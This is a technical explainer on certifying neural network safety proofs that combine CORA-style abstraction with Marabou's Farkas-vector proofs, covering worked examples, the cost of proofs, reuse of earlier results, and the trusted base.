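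That encoding could lead to a false safety claim. Suppose outputs of 0.2 or less are unsafe. The remaining neurons have bounds $[0.18, 0.22]$ and $[1.4, 2]$ and outgoing weights $-5$ and 1, so together they contribute at least $-5 \cdot 0.22 + 1.4 = 0.3$. With the wrong interval, the abstract output is never below $0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$. Marabou would correctly return UNSAT and could write a valid proof. The over-approximation proof, which uses the right interval, would also be valid. Together, the two proofs would imply that the original network never outputs 0.2 or less, but it outputs exactly 0.2 at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$.

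The paper also gets the output range wrong. It calculates the range as $-5 \cdot [0.18, 0.22] + [1.4, 2] + [-0.55, -0.45]$, which equals $[-0.25, 0.65]$, not the printed $[-0.05, 0.45]$. The error comes from not swapping the ends of the interval when multiplying by a negative weight. Neither mistake affects the joining rule or the general formulas for the encodings. A checker that built Marabou's constraints from $\hat f$ itself would find the wrong bias interval immediately, but one that checked each proof separately would accept both proofs.

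### When the algorithm writes the proofs

A tool usually doesn't know in advance how small an abstract network can be before it becomes too inexact. Elboher and colleagues therefore put the proofs at the end of a refinement loop:

1. Build an abstract network $\hat f$ from $f$.
2. Run the verifier on $\langle \hat f, P, Q\rangle$ without producing a proof.
3. If the answer is SAT, return the counterexample if it is real. If it is spurious, refine $\hat f$ and go back to step 2.
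4. If the answer is UNSAT, run the verifier on the same query again, this time with proof production. Produce the over-approximation proof for the same $\hat f$ and return both proofs.

The loop doesn't produce proofs for abstract networks that it later discards. However, it solves the query on the last abstract network twice, and that network is normally the largest.

Whether repeating the last query saves time depends on how much proof production slows the verifier down. Isac and colleagues measured a slowdown of 5.7%. At that rate, and with rounds of equal length, repeating the last query would be faster than producing a proof in every round only if the loop needed 19 rounds or more. But a verifier that doesn't have to produce a proof can also use the bound-tightening methods that were switched off for that measurement, and it can run in parallel, which Marabou's proof production did not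 support in 2024.

Memory is another reason to delay the proofs. In the experiments for *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, the earlier version of proof-producing Marabou exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing unneeded lemmas during the search eliminated these failures, though 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

The run in step 4 can fail even though step 2 returned UNSAT. It may run out of time or memory, or rounding errors may invalidate one of the Farkas vectors. The tool then has an answer without a proof. It could try again with another abstract network, since any $\hat f$ for which both proofs succeed works.

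The loop ends as long as the verifier settles each query and refinement eventually restores the original network. CORA's verification procedure guarantees the second condition. It starts with a small fraction of the neurons and raises the fraction, up to 100%, whenever the reduced network is too inexact. At 100%, the network is the original $f$, so the query proof applies to it directly. The complete procedure can therefore settle every query in principle, even though a single abstract network may not.

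Elboher and colleagues would also like to add residual reasoning, in which the verifier reuses some of what it learned from one abstract network on the refined one. This would complicate the certificate, because the query proof would have a gap wherever the verifier skipped part of the search that it had already ruled out on the earlier network. Filling the gap would require the earlier network's proof for that part and a proof that the earlier network covers the refined one.

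All of this is still a design. The paper appeared as an extended abstract at SAIV 2025, a symposium on AI verification. It presents the method as work in progress, with implementation and measurement as the next steps. No implementation seems to have appeared since. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, published later that year, which shortens proofs about a single network and leaves support for abstract interpretation to future work.

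## What does a combined proof look like on a small network?

The following network is a made-up example, small enough for a reader to check every number in both proofs by hand. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = 1 + h_1 - 4h_2.$$

Up to $x = 0.5$, the second neuron is inactive and $y = 1 + x$, which rises from 1 to 1.5. Above that, $y = 3 - 3x$, which falls to 0 at $x = 1$. So the true range of $y$ is $[0, 1.5]$.

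CORA's method can delete $h_2$, which has bounds $[0, 0.5]$ and an outgoing weight of $-4$. The deletion adds the interval $-4 \cdot [0, 0.5] = [-2, 0]$ to the output bias, so the abstract network is

$$\hat y = 1 + h_1 + e, \qquad -2 \le e \le 0.$$

The abstract network's output range is $[-1, 2]$. The output can go as low as $-1$ because the abstract network allows $e = -2$ at every $x$, while in the original network $h_2$ contributes $-2$ only at $x = 1$.

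The three cases below use this network with different thresholds for an unsafe output. The combined proof succeeds in the first case and needs a refinement in the second. In the third, a mistake in the abstraction leads to a false claim.

### Case A: outputs of −1.5 or less are unsafe

For the over-approximation proof, the checker receives $f$, $P = [0, 1]$, $\hat f$ and the information that neuron 2 is gone. It then takes three steps:

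1. It computes bounds for the deleted neuron. Since $x$ is in $[0, 1]$, $x - 0.5$ is in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and ReLU turns this into $[0, 0.5]$.
2. It compares the parts that both networks share. In each, $h_1$ has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1, and the output has bias 1.
3. It computes $-4 \cdot [0, 0.5] = [-2, 0]$ and confirms that the bias interval in $\hat f$ contains this.

The set $\hat f(x)$ contains $f(x)$ for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$, because $e = -4h_2$ is always allowed. At $x = 0.75$, for example, $h_2$ is 0.25, and $e = -1$ gives the original output of 0.75.

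The query proof treats $e$ as an extra input. Let $z_1$ be the value that neuron 1 receives, and let $k$ be a variable fixed at 1, which stands for the constant in the output equation. The query has two equations,

$$x - z_1 = 0 \quad (1), \qquad\qquad y - h_1 - e - k = 0 \quad (2),$$

the constraint $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$, and the bounds $0 \le x \le 1$, $-2 \le e \le 0$, $k = 1$, $h_1 \ge 0$ and $y \le -1.5$.

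The whole proof tree is one leaf with the Farkas vector $w = [0, 1]^\top$. To check it, the checker does the following:

1. It builds the equations, bounds and ReLU constraint from $\hat f$, $P$ and $Q$, and confirms that they match the root of the tree.
2. It multiplies the equations by $w$, which leaves $y - h_1 - e - k$.
3. It inserts the upper bound of $y$ and the lower bounds of the other three variables. The largest possible value is $-1.5 - 0 + 2 - 1 = -0.5$.
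4. Since $-0.5$ is negative, the expression can never be 0, so no solution exists.

The sign of the vector matters. With $w = [0, -1]^\top$, the expression would be $h_1 + e + k - y$, whose largest value depends on the lower bound of $y$. The query doesn't give $y$ a lower bound, so the checker would reject that vector even though it describes the same equation.

The final step combines the two proofs. Suppose some $x$ in $[0, 1]$ had $f(x) \le -1.5$. By the over-approximation proof, that $x$ together with $e = -4h_2$ would satisfy every constraint in the abstract query. The query proof shows that no values satisfy them all, so $f(x) > -1.5$ everywhere on $P$.

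A direct proof about $f$ would contain almost the same calculation. The output equation becomes $y - h_1 + 4h_2 - k = 0$, and the left side is at most $-1.5 - 0 + 4 \cdot 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The difference is that a direct proof has to justify the bound $h_2 \le 0.5$ inside the query proof, for instance with a lemma, whereas the combined proof justifies it in the over-approximation proof.

For a general threshold $t$, the largest value in step 3 is $t + 1$. The same vector therefore works for every threshold below $-1$. The original network is safe for every threshold below 0, so the claim is also true for thresholds from $-1$ up to 0, but this abstract network cannot prove it.

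### Case B: outputs of −0.5 or less are unsafe

The over-approximation proof from Case A still holds because it doesn't depend on the unsafe outputs. But the vector from Case A now gives a largest value of $-0.5 - 0 + 2 - 1 = 0.5$, which is not a contradiction. The verifier finds a counterexample at $x = 0$ and $e = -2$, where $\hat y = -1$. The tool discards $e$ and runs the original network, which gives $f(0) = 1$, so the counterexample is spurious.

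The tool refines the abstract network by restoring $h_2$, the only deleted neuron, so the refined network is $f$ itself. The over-approximation proof is now only a comparison of weights and biases, and the query proof must establish the safety property for $f$ directly.

With an extra variable $a_i = h_i - z_i \ge 0$ for each ReLU neuron, as in PICID, the query has five equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
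x - z_1 &= 0 && (1)\\
x - z_2 - 0.5k &= 0 && (2)\\
y - h_1 + 4h_2 - k &= 0 && (3)\\
h_1 - z_1 - a_1 &= 0 && (4)\\
h_2 - z_2 - a_2 &= 0 && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

The verifier splits on neuron 2, which gives a tree with two leaves:

| Neuron 2 | Bounds added | Farkas vector | Resulting expression | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $z_2 \le 0$, $h_2 \le 0$ | $[0, 0, 1, 0, 0]^\top$ | $y - h_1 + 4h_2 - k$ | $-0.5 - 0 + 0 - 1 = -1.5$ |
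| Active | $z_2 \ge 0$, $a_2 \le 0$ | $[-1, 4, 1, 1, -4]^\top$ | $y + 3x - a_1 + 4a_2 - 3k$ | $-0.5 + 3 - 0 + 0 - 3 = -0.5$ |

The checker confirms that the added bounds are the two phases of neuron 2, then recomputes both expressions. The proof needs the bounds from the split because, before the split, $a_2$ can be as large as 1 and the second expression could reach 3.5.

For a threshold $t$, the two largest values are $t - 1$ and $t$. These vectors therefore prove safety for every threshold below 0, which covers every true claim of this form about the network.

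#### Two proofs without a split

A verifier that tightens bounds can prove Case B without splitting. It needs two lemmas:

1. Since $z_2 = x - 0.5$ is at most 0.5, $h_2$ is at most 0.5 too.
2. Equation (3) then gives $h_1 \le -0.5 + 4 \cdot 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. Because $a_1 \ge 0$, $x$ cannot exceed $h_1$, so $x \le 0.5$ and $z_2 \le 0$. Neuron 2 is therefore inactive, which means $h_2 \le 0$.

With $h_2 \le 0$ in place, the vector from the inactive leaf finishes the proof at the root.

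The second lemma uses an upper bound on $h_2$ to prove a tighter one. The checker must start from the earlier bound, 0.5, because starting from the new bound, 0, would make the proof circular. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* avoids such cycles by numbering lemmas in the order the verifier learned them. Its algorithm considers only lower-numbered lemmas when it looks for the ones a lemma depends on, and a checker needs the same rule.

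The other route uses the triangle relaxation, a standard way to enclose a ReLU neuron between straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output is never above the line that joins the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, builds certificates from this inequality in exact fractions. For neuron 2, with $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, it says that

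$$h_2 \le \tfrac{u}{u - l}(z_2 - l) = \tfrac12 (z_2 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac{x}{2}.$$

Five inequalities now contradict each other:

| Inequality | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $y \le -\frac12$ | Unsafe set | 1 |
| $h_1 - 4h_2 - y \le -1$ | Output equation | 1 |
| $h_2 - \frac{x}{2} \le 0$ | Triangle relaxation | 4 |
| $x - h_1 \le 0$ | ReLU of neuron 1 | 1 |
| $x \le 1$ | Input set | 1 |

Adding the multiplied inequalities cancels every variable on the left and leaves $-\frac12$ on the right, which gives $0 \le -\frac12$. Gokavarapu proves that a contradictory system with $d$ variables always has a certificate that uses at most $d + 1$ of its inequalities. This system has four variables, and its certificate uses five inequalities.

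The triangle relaxation succeeds where the abstract network failed because it keeps a link between $h_2$ and $x$. When $x$ is 0, the relaxation forces $h_2$ to be 0, while the interval for $e$ still allows $-2$. But the 2022 checker of Isac and colleagues would not accept this proof as it stands, because its rules for ReLU lemmas don't include the triangle inequality.

### Case C: outputs of 0.25 or less are unsafe

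This claim is false. The original network outputs 0 at $x = 1$, and its output is unsafe from $x = 11/12$ upward.

Suppose someone runs the abstraction tool with the input set $[0, 0.5]$ by mistake, while the claim and the verifier both use $[0, 1]$. On the smaller set, $x - 0.5$ is never positive, so the tool computes the bounds $[0, 0]$ for $h_2$. Deleting $h_2$ then looks harmless because, as Ladner and Althoff point out, removing ReLU neurons whose output is always 0 on the input set causes no approximation error. The new bias interval is $-4 \cdot [0, 0] = [0, 0]$, and the abstract network is $\hat y = 1 + h_1$.

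The verifier then checks this network on $[0, 1]$. The vector from Case A again gives $y - h_1 - e - k$, now with $e = 0$ and $y \le 0.25$. Its largest value is $0.25 - 0 - 0 - 1 = -0.75$, so the query proof is valid.

There are now two true statements and a false conclusion:

- For every $x$ in $[0, 0.5]$, $f(x) \in \hat f(x)$. This is true, and the two networks are in fact identical there.
- For every $x$ in $[0, 1]$, $\hat f(x)$ contains no output of 0.25 or less. This is true because $\hat y$ is never below 1.
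- For every $x$ in $[0, 1]$, $f(x)$ is above 0.25. This is false because $f(1) = 0$.

Together the first two statements prove only that $f$ is safe on $[0, 0.5]$.

Checking the query proof could not reveal the mistake. The expression in this proof doesn't contain $x$, so the same vector would be valid for any input set. The proof depends on $P$ only through the interval for $e$, which it takes from $\hat f$ as given. The equations in the over-approximation proof also hold, because the remaining weights match and $-4 \cdot [0, 0] = [0, 0]$.

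The base-abs rule in the proof system of Elboher and colleagues catches the mistake because it requires the input box used for the bounds to contain $P$. The box $[0, 0.5]$ does not contain $[0, 1]$, so the checker rejects the proof. This works only if the checker takes $P$ from the final claim. If the over-approximation proof came with its own copy of $P$, that copy would be $[0, 0.5]$ and the box would meet the requirement.

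A checker that recomputes the bounds from the claim's $P$ also finds the mistake. It gets $[0, 0.5]$ for $h_2$ and needs a bias interval that contains $[-2, 0]$, but $\hat f$ has only $[0, 0]$.

The tool might instead supply evidence for its bounds. Gokavarapu gives an example of a certificate that a neuron is always inactive, and the same kind of certificate for neuron 2 would add two inequalities, each with multiplier 1:

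$$(x \le 0.5) \;+\; (z_2 - x \le -0.5) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_2 \le 0.$$

In the claim, the first inequality is $x \le 1$. The sum then gives only $z_2 \le 0.5$, so the checker rejects the certificate.

With the correct interval $[-2, 0]$, the abstract query is SAT. If the verifier returns $x = 1$ with $e = -2$, the tool computes $f(1) = 0$, which confirms that the counterexample is real. If the verifier returns $x = 0$ with $e = -2$, the counterexample is spurious, and the tool restores $h_2$ before it finds the real one.

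### What the certificate contains and who computes it

Marabou's query proof is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, according to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023). The over-approximation proof doesn't strictly need a list of deleted neurons, but including one means the checker doesn't have to compute which rows of $f$ remain.

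The table shows one way to divide the work so that the checker takes as little as possible on trust:

| Item | In Case A | Who supplies or computes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | | |
| Original network $f$ | Two hidden neurons, with their weights and biases | The person making the claim |
| Input set $P$ and unsafe set $Q$ | $0 \le x \le 1$ and $y \le -1.5$ | The person making the claim |
| **Shared by both proofs** | | |
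| Abstract network $\hat f$ | $1 + h_1 + e$ with $e \in [-2, 0]$ | CORA |
| **Over-approximation proof** | | |
| Deleted neurons | Neuron 2 | CORA |
| Bounds on deleted neurons | $h_2 \in [0, 0.5]$ | The checker, or CORA with evidence if intervals are too loose |
| Networks in between | $f$ with the interval $[0, 0]$ added to each bias | The checker |
| **Query proof** | | |
| Equations, bounds and ReLU constraints | Two equations, bounds on $x$, $e$, $k$, $h_1$ and $y$, and one ReLU constraint | The checker, which compares them with Marabou's |
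| Map from neurons to variables | Which column stands for $x$, $e$, $h_1$ and so on | The program that passes the query to Marabou |
| Case splits | None | Marabou |
| Lemmas | None | Marabou |
| Farkas vectors | $[0, 1]^\top$ | Marabou |
| **Computed during checking** | | |
| Combined expressions and their largest values | $y - h_1 - e - k$, at most $-0.5$ | The checker |

The row for equations and bounds takes more work than it may seem to. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes queries in which the bounds on hidden neurons come from propagating the input bounds forward through the network before the search starts. Its checker receives these bounds as part of the query. A checker that builds the query from $\hat f$ has to repeat that calculation, or it has nothing to compare the bounds with.

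In Case B, the list of deleted neurons is empty and $\hat f$ is a copy of $f$. The query proof has either one split and two Farkas vectors, or no split and three vectors, one for each of two lemmas and one for the contradiction.

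## Does abstraction make the proof cheaper?

Elboher and colleagues expected combined proofs to be considerably smaller than direct ones, because an abstract network has fewer neurons and takes less time to verify. Their paper contains no measurements. For now, the argument that combined proofs are smaller is based on how the two parts of the proof grow with the network, and on older experiments that timed verification without producing proofs.

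### Where the saving would come from

Checking the over-approximation proof takes little computation. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, so it has $5 \cdot 50 + 5 \cdot 50^2 + 50 \cdot 5 = 13{,}000$ weights. Interval bound propagation uses each weight twice, once for a lower bound and once for an upper bound, so a checker can recompute all the bounds with about 26,000 multiplications.

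The query proof is usually far larger than the over-approximation proof. To check one Farkas vector, the checker multiplies it by the constraint matrix. Gokavarapu shows that this takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the matrix, most of which are the network's weights. Checking a vector without zeros therefore takes roughly 13,000 multiplications, about half as many as checking the entire over-approximation proof. In the experiments for *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs contained 302,021 vectors on average. Vectors with many zeros take fewer multiplications, but the over-approximation proof would still be a tiny part of the total work.

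Abstraction can shrink the query proof by shortening its vectors, since each vector has one entry per equation and a smaller network has fewer equations. It can also reduce the number of case splits, which matters much more because each split can double the size of the tree below it. Removing ten neurons that the verifier would have split on makes the worst-case tree $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times smaller.

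However, many of the neurons that CORA deletes would never have caused a split. If a neuron's input bounds don't cross zero, the neuron is stable: its phase is fixed in advance, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it. CORA looks for neurons whose outputs vary little, and in a ReLU network many of these are stable. For example, in the network $y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between 20 and 21, both neurons are always active. Deleting the second one made the query smaller but saved no splits. The number of neurons removed can therefore overstate the reduction in work. The new bias intervals also loosen the constraints, so the verifier may need extra splits on the remaining neurons.

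In exact arithmetic, the fractions in a Farkas check stay fairly short because each product contains only one weight. Interval bounds multiply each layer's weights by the previous layer's results, so with single-precision weights, exact bounds gain roughly 24 binary digits or more per layer. A checker can keep the numbers short by rounding each interval outward after every layer, as long as the bias intervals in $\hat f$ are wide enough to contain the rounded results.

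Failed rounds are another cost. Suppose the verifier needs times $t_1, \dots, t_k$ for the rounds of the refinement loop, $t_p$ to repeat the last round with proofs, and $T$ to produce a direct proof for $f$. If we ignore the time for building the abstract networks, the loop saves time only if

$$t_1 + \dots + t_k + t_p < T.$$

Checking the certificate doesn't require repeating the failed rounds, so a combined proof that takes longer to produce could still be worthwhile if many people check it.

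### Verification time with and without abstraction

In experiments published in 2020, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz ran Marabou with and without their merging method on 90 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 hours each. Marabou solved 58 queries with merging and 35 without it. On the queries that both versions solved, merging reduced the median solving time from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds.

The abstract networks that settled these queries were larger than the originals. They had 385 neurons on average, counting inputs and outputs, while an ACAS Xu network has 310. Because the method splits neurons before it merges them, refinement moves the abstract network back towards as many as 1,200 hidden neurons, rather than the original 300. The researchers presume that the queries were still easier because many of the original neurons remained merged.

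Going from 310 to 385 neurons would make each Farkas vector in the proof about a quarter longer, so the proof would need about a fifth fewer vectors to stay the same size. The median solving time fell 61-fold, which suggests that the number of vectors would fall by much more than a fifth, though time is only a rough guide to that number.

They also tried 900 robustness queries, using inputs where the network's top piece of advice was clearly ahead of the runner-up. The final abstract networks averaged 104 neurons, and the median time fell from 15.07 seconds to 0.026 on the 805 queries that both versions solved. But Marabou without merging solved 893, so abstraction failed on 88 queries, about one in ten, that the verifier could solve directly.

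In 2022, Liu and colleagues reran the merging method on ACAS Xu robustness queries, with 900 queries at each of four perturbation sizes and a one-hour limit. When the method succeeded, the final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the originals, so refinement had undone the reduction in a typical query. At the largest perturbation, the method solved 233 of the 900 queries with one way of choosing the first abstract network and 327 with the other.

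Their own tool, which can freeze neurons as well as merge them, solved 886 of the same 900 queries. Its final networks were 10 to 30% smaller than the originals across the four perturbation sizes. It starts with an advantage because its preparation step at most doubles the network's size.

They also compared Marabou with and without their tool on a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. Each row of this table covers 25 queries with a limit of ten hours:

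| Perturbation | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with abstraction | Average time, Marabou alone (s) | Average time with abstraction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 | 972 |
| 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 | 2,458 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 | 8,057 |

The averages seem to count an unsolved query as taking the full ten hours, so they understate how long Marabou would need for the hardest ones. Abstraction slowed down the easiest queries but was about seven times as fast at a perturbation of 0.03. This pattern is encouraging for proofs, since slow queries tend to have large proof trees. An easy query probably has a small direct proof already.

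Ladner and Althoff reported in 2023 that CORA's reduction can shrink a network to a fraction of its neurons and cut verification time to a similar degree. They verified the reduced networks by propagating zonotopes through the layers, without splitting on neurons. Their result is good evidence that the reduction saves time, but we can't infer from it how much a tree of case splits would shrink.

### Removing unneeded lemmas

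A proof can also become smaller while the network stays the same. Marabou records a lemma each time a ReLU rule tightens a bound, and many of these lemmas turn out to be irrelevant. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, published in November 2025, presents a way to remove them during the search. Whenever the verifier reaches a contradiction at a leaf, the algorithm does the following:

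1. It computes the combined expression $w^\top A V = \sum_j c_j V_j$ and, as PICID does, looks up where the bounds in the contradiction came from. If a lemma supplied one of them, the leaf depends on that lemma.
2. It tries to drop some of these lemmas. Going back from a lemma's bound to the query's original bound raises the largest possible value of the expression by $|c_j|$ times the difference between the bounds. The algorithm drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the value is no longer negative.
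3. It repeats this for the vectors that justify the remaining lemmas, since they may depend on earlier lemmas.

Once the verifier has finished with a part of the tree, it deletes any lemma from that part that no vector depends on.

The network $y = 1 + h_1 - 4h_2$ from the previous section shows how the second step works. Suppose the query includes the bound $h_2 \le 0.5$, a lemma tightens it to $h_2 \le 0$, and the contradiction uses the expression $y - h_1 + 4h_2 - k$. If outputs of $-0.5$ or less are unsafe, the expression's largest value is $-1.5$. Without the lemma, it would rise by $4 \cdot 0.5 = 2$ to $0.5$, which is no longer negative, so the lemma has to stay. If only outputs of $-1.5$ or less are unsafe, the largest value is $-2.5$ with the lemma and $-0.5$ without it. Both are negative, so the algorithm can drop the lemma.

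The printed algorithm has a small mistake at the boundary. With a threshold of exactly $-1$, the value is $-2$ with the lemma and 0 without it, and 0 is not a contradiction. The algorithm would still drop the lemma, because it allows the increase to equal the available slack. A checker would reject the resulting proof, so the mistake could turn a valid proof into an invalid one but couldn't get a false claim accepted.

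A second version of the algorithm changes the order by first trying to drop lemmas that depend on many others, since removing one of these may make several more unnecessary. The table gives this version's averages over the queries that every method in the comparison solved. "CORA" here is a benchmark of image classifiers, not the abstraction tool.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before (s) | Checking time after (s) | Change in verification time |
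|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | +8% |
| Cersyve | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | +20% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 | +10% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1% |
| Robotics | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +7% |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +8% |

Abstraction reduced proof size by 37 to 82% and checking time by about 30 to 88%. Verification took 7 to 20% longer on five of the benchmarks and was slightly faster on MaxLeaky. On the CORA benchmark, checking the original proofs took longer than verification, which averaged 1,278 seconds.

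Most of the reduction comes from finding the dependencies without trying to drop any. On ACAS Xu, this step alone removed 80% of the vectors and raised the number of UNSAT answers from 82 to 107, because Marabou no longer ran out of memory. The version in the table gave only 96 UNSAT answers, and 20 of its queries ran out of memory.

Minimisation should also work on abstract networks, because the extra-input encoding uses only constraints that the algorithm already handles. Minimisation would delete lemmas, while abstraction could remove leaves and shorten vectors.

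However, the savings may not multiply, because both methods use up the same slack. In the example with a threshold of $-1.5$, dropping the lemma raises the largest value from $-2.5$ to $-0.5$. Replacing $h_2$ with the interval $[-2, 0]$ also gives $-0.5$, as in Case A of the previous section. An abstract network that is barely precise enough leaves little slack, so its proof may need most of its lemmas.

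### Reusing earlier proofs

A refinement loop solves several similar queries in a row, so reusing results could make the failed rounds less wasteful. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) does this for a series of queries on one network. It saves the combinations of neuron phases that led to contradictions, called conflicts, and gives them to a SAT solver when the next query starts. This is sound if the new query's input set and unsafe set are contained in the old ones, because narrowing a query cannot make an impossible combination possible.

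The same condition would let a certificate reuse the old Farkas vectors. These vectors stay valid when bounds tighten, just as they stay valid after a case split.

They implemented the method in Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- To find how far each of 1,000 digit images can change before the classification may change, Marabou tries a series of perturbation sizes. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of images it finished within the limit rose from 160 to 185.
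- For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, Marabou splits the input set into smaller pieces when it runs out of time. The average fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
- To explain a traffic-sign classifier's decisions, Marabou searches for a small set of pixels that fixes the result. The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search made faster progress after the first 20 seconds or so.

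Refinement changes the network, so the theorem of Elsaleh and colleagues doesn't apply directly, but CORA's way of deleting neurons allows a similar argument. If the deleted neurons' bounds are valid for the refined network, every run of the refined network corresponds to a run of the coarser one in which the shared neurons have the same values. A combination of phases that is impossible in the coarser network is therefore impossible in the refined one too. A certificate would have to prove this match between neurons, because containment of the outputs alone doesn't show which hidden phases are possible. The argument fails for merging by maximum and minimum, which changes the neurons' values.

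#### Reuse after compression

Developers often compress a network after verifying it, for example by quantising it (storing the weights with fewer digits) or pruning it (removing connections or neurons). *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses the original network's proof to verify the compressed one. It extracts a minimal unsat core from each contradiction, which is a set of phase choices that contradict each other but become consistent if any one is removed. It then tests whether each core is still contradictory in the compressed network, and searches further only where it isn't.

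On quantised ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the cores remained valid in every case, and all of them did in 17.4% of cases. Verification was on average 14.1 times as fast as starting again. For digit classifiers with a fifth of their connections removed, it was on average 9.2 times as fast, but three queries became much slower, and in 16.7% of cases no more than a fifth of the cores remained valid. Li and Li compared their method with a basic solver they had written themselves, so the speed-ups would probably differ with a state-of-the-art verifier.

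A compressed network also needs a new over-approximation proof. Occasionally the same $\hat f$ could cover both versions, and the query proof could then be reused unchanged. Because CORA copies all other weights exactly, this works only if every change is to the neurons that CORA deleted and their new contributions stay inside the bias intervals. Quantisation normally fails this condition because it changes weights throughout the network.

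#### When sharing a proof doesn't pay

Another method proves that every value in a box at some hidden layer leads to a safe output, then saves the box as a template. For a later query, the verifier computes bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the query is proved. A certificate for the query could consist of the bounds, the comparison with the template and the template's proof.

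Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speed-up. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $k$ the layer with the templates and $\rho$ the fraction of queries that fit inside one. If $o$ is the cost of building and searching the templates, as a share of the normal verification time, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + o - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}}.$$

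For a seven-layer network with templates at layer 2 and an overhead of 10%, the speedup $S$ is about 1.35 if half the queries fit a template. If only a tenth fit, $S$ is about 0.97, so the templates make verification slower.

Unstable neurons limit how many queries one template can cover. A template that covers several queries has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. More unstable neurons make the bounds looser in later layers, until the verifier can no longer prove that the template is safe. FastCert, a tool by Das and colleagues, samples a few queries to decide whether to use templates and where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the earlier template method.

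Using one abstract network for many queries involves a similar trade-off. The network has to cover an input set large enough for all of them, which widens its bias intervals and makes spurious counterexamples more likely in each query.

### How large a network can have a checkable proof?

As of 2026, the largest network in published experiments with complete Farkas proofs appears to be the digit classifier from the CORA benchmark in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. It has 1,750 ReLU neurons in seven layers of 250, and about 570,000 weights. Even with minimisation, Marabou returned UNSAT on at most 122 of the 189 queries, and the other 67 reached the five-hour limit. PICID's largest networks had 1,024 neurons. NeuralSAT's shorter proofs may extend to larger networks, but checking them relies on Gurobi.

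Verifiers that don't produce proofs can handle much larger networks. Some entrants in VNN-COMP 2022 verified queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, about 240 times as many as the digit classifier has. Proof-producing Marabou reasonably scales to only four VNN-COMP benchmarks, and the minimisation experiments used all of them.

Abstraction is unlikely to close this gap on its own. CORA would have to delete nearly all of VGG-16's neurons to reach a size for which Marabou can produce proofs. One pass of interval bounds through VGG-16 is feasible, but the bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, and wide bounds on the deleted neurons make the abstract network too inexact.

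## What must still be trusted once both proofs have been checked?

Once both proofs have passed a correct check, the guarantee doesn't depend on how CORA and Marabou found them. It still depends on the trusted base, which contains every part where a mistake could get a false claim accepted. A mistake that only causes certificates to be rejected wastes time but doesn't make the verdict unsafe.

In the order in which a claim passes through them, the parts are:

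1. the program that reads the original network $f$ from its file;
2. the translation of the safety property into $P$ and $Q$;
3. the construction of the query on $\hat f$, including any preprocessing before the proof starts;
4. the checker for the over-approximation proof;
5. the checker for the query proof;
6. the step that joins the two results.

The compilers, arithmetic libraries and processors that run the checkers also belong to the trusted base.

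The file that contains $\hat f$ does not need to be trusted. Suppose the checker misreads one of its weights. If it reads the file once and uses the result for both proofs, it checks both against the same misread network. Either a proof fails, or the misread network is safe and covers $f$, which is enough for the claim. Misreading a weight of $f$ is dangerous, though, because the proofs must be about the network that people will use.

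### Reading the network and the property

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file, a standard format for trained networks, and the property from a file written in VNN-LIB. Neither format had a precise definition when the field adopted it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation explains the convolution operator in a single sentence and refers readers to other software for the details of several other operators. Anyone writing a parser has to guess the rest. A program can mishandle a single operator without anyone noticing, as happened with the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which made two verifiers report unsafe networks as safe. A plain ReLU network carries less risk because its file holds little more than weight matrices and bias vectors.

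The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define a new version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, with a grammar, a type system and a semantics that assigns an exact mathematical problem to every query. They also formalised the standard in Agda, so others can prove theorems about tools that read or write it.

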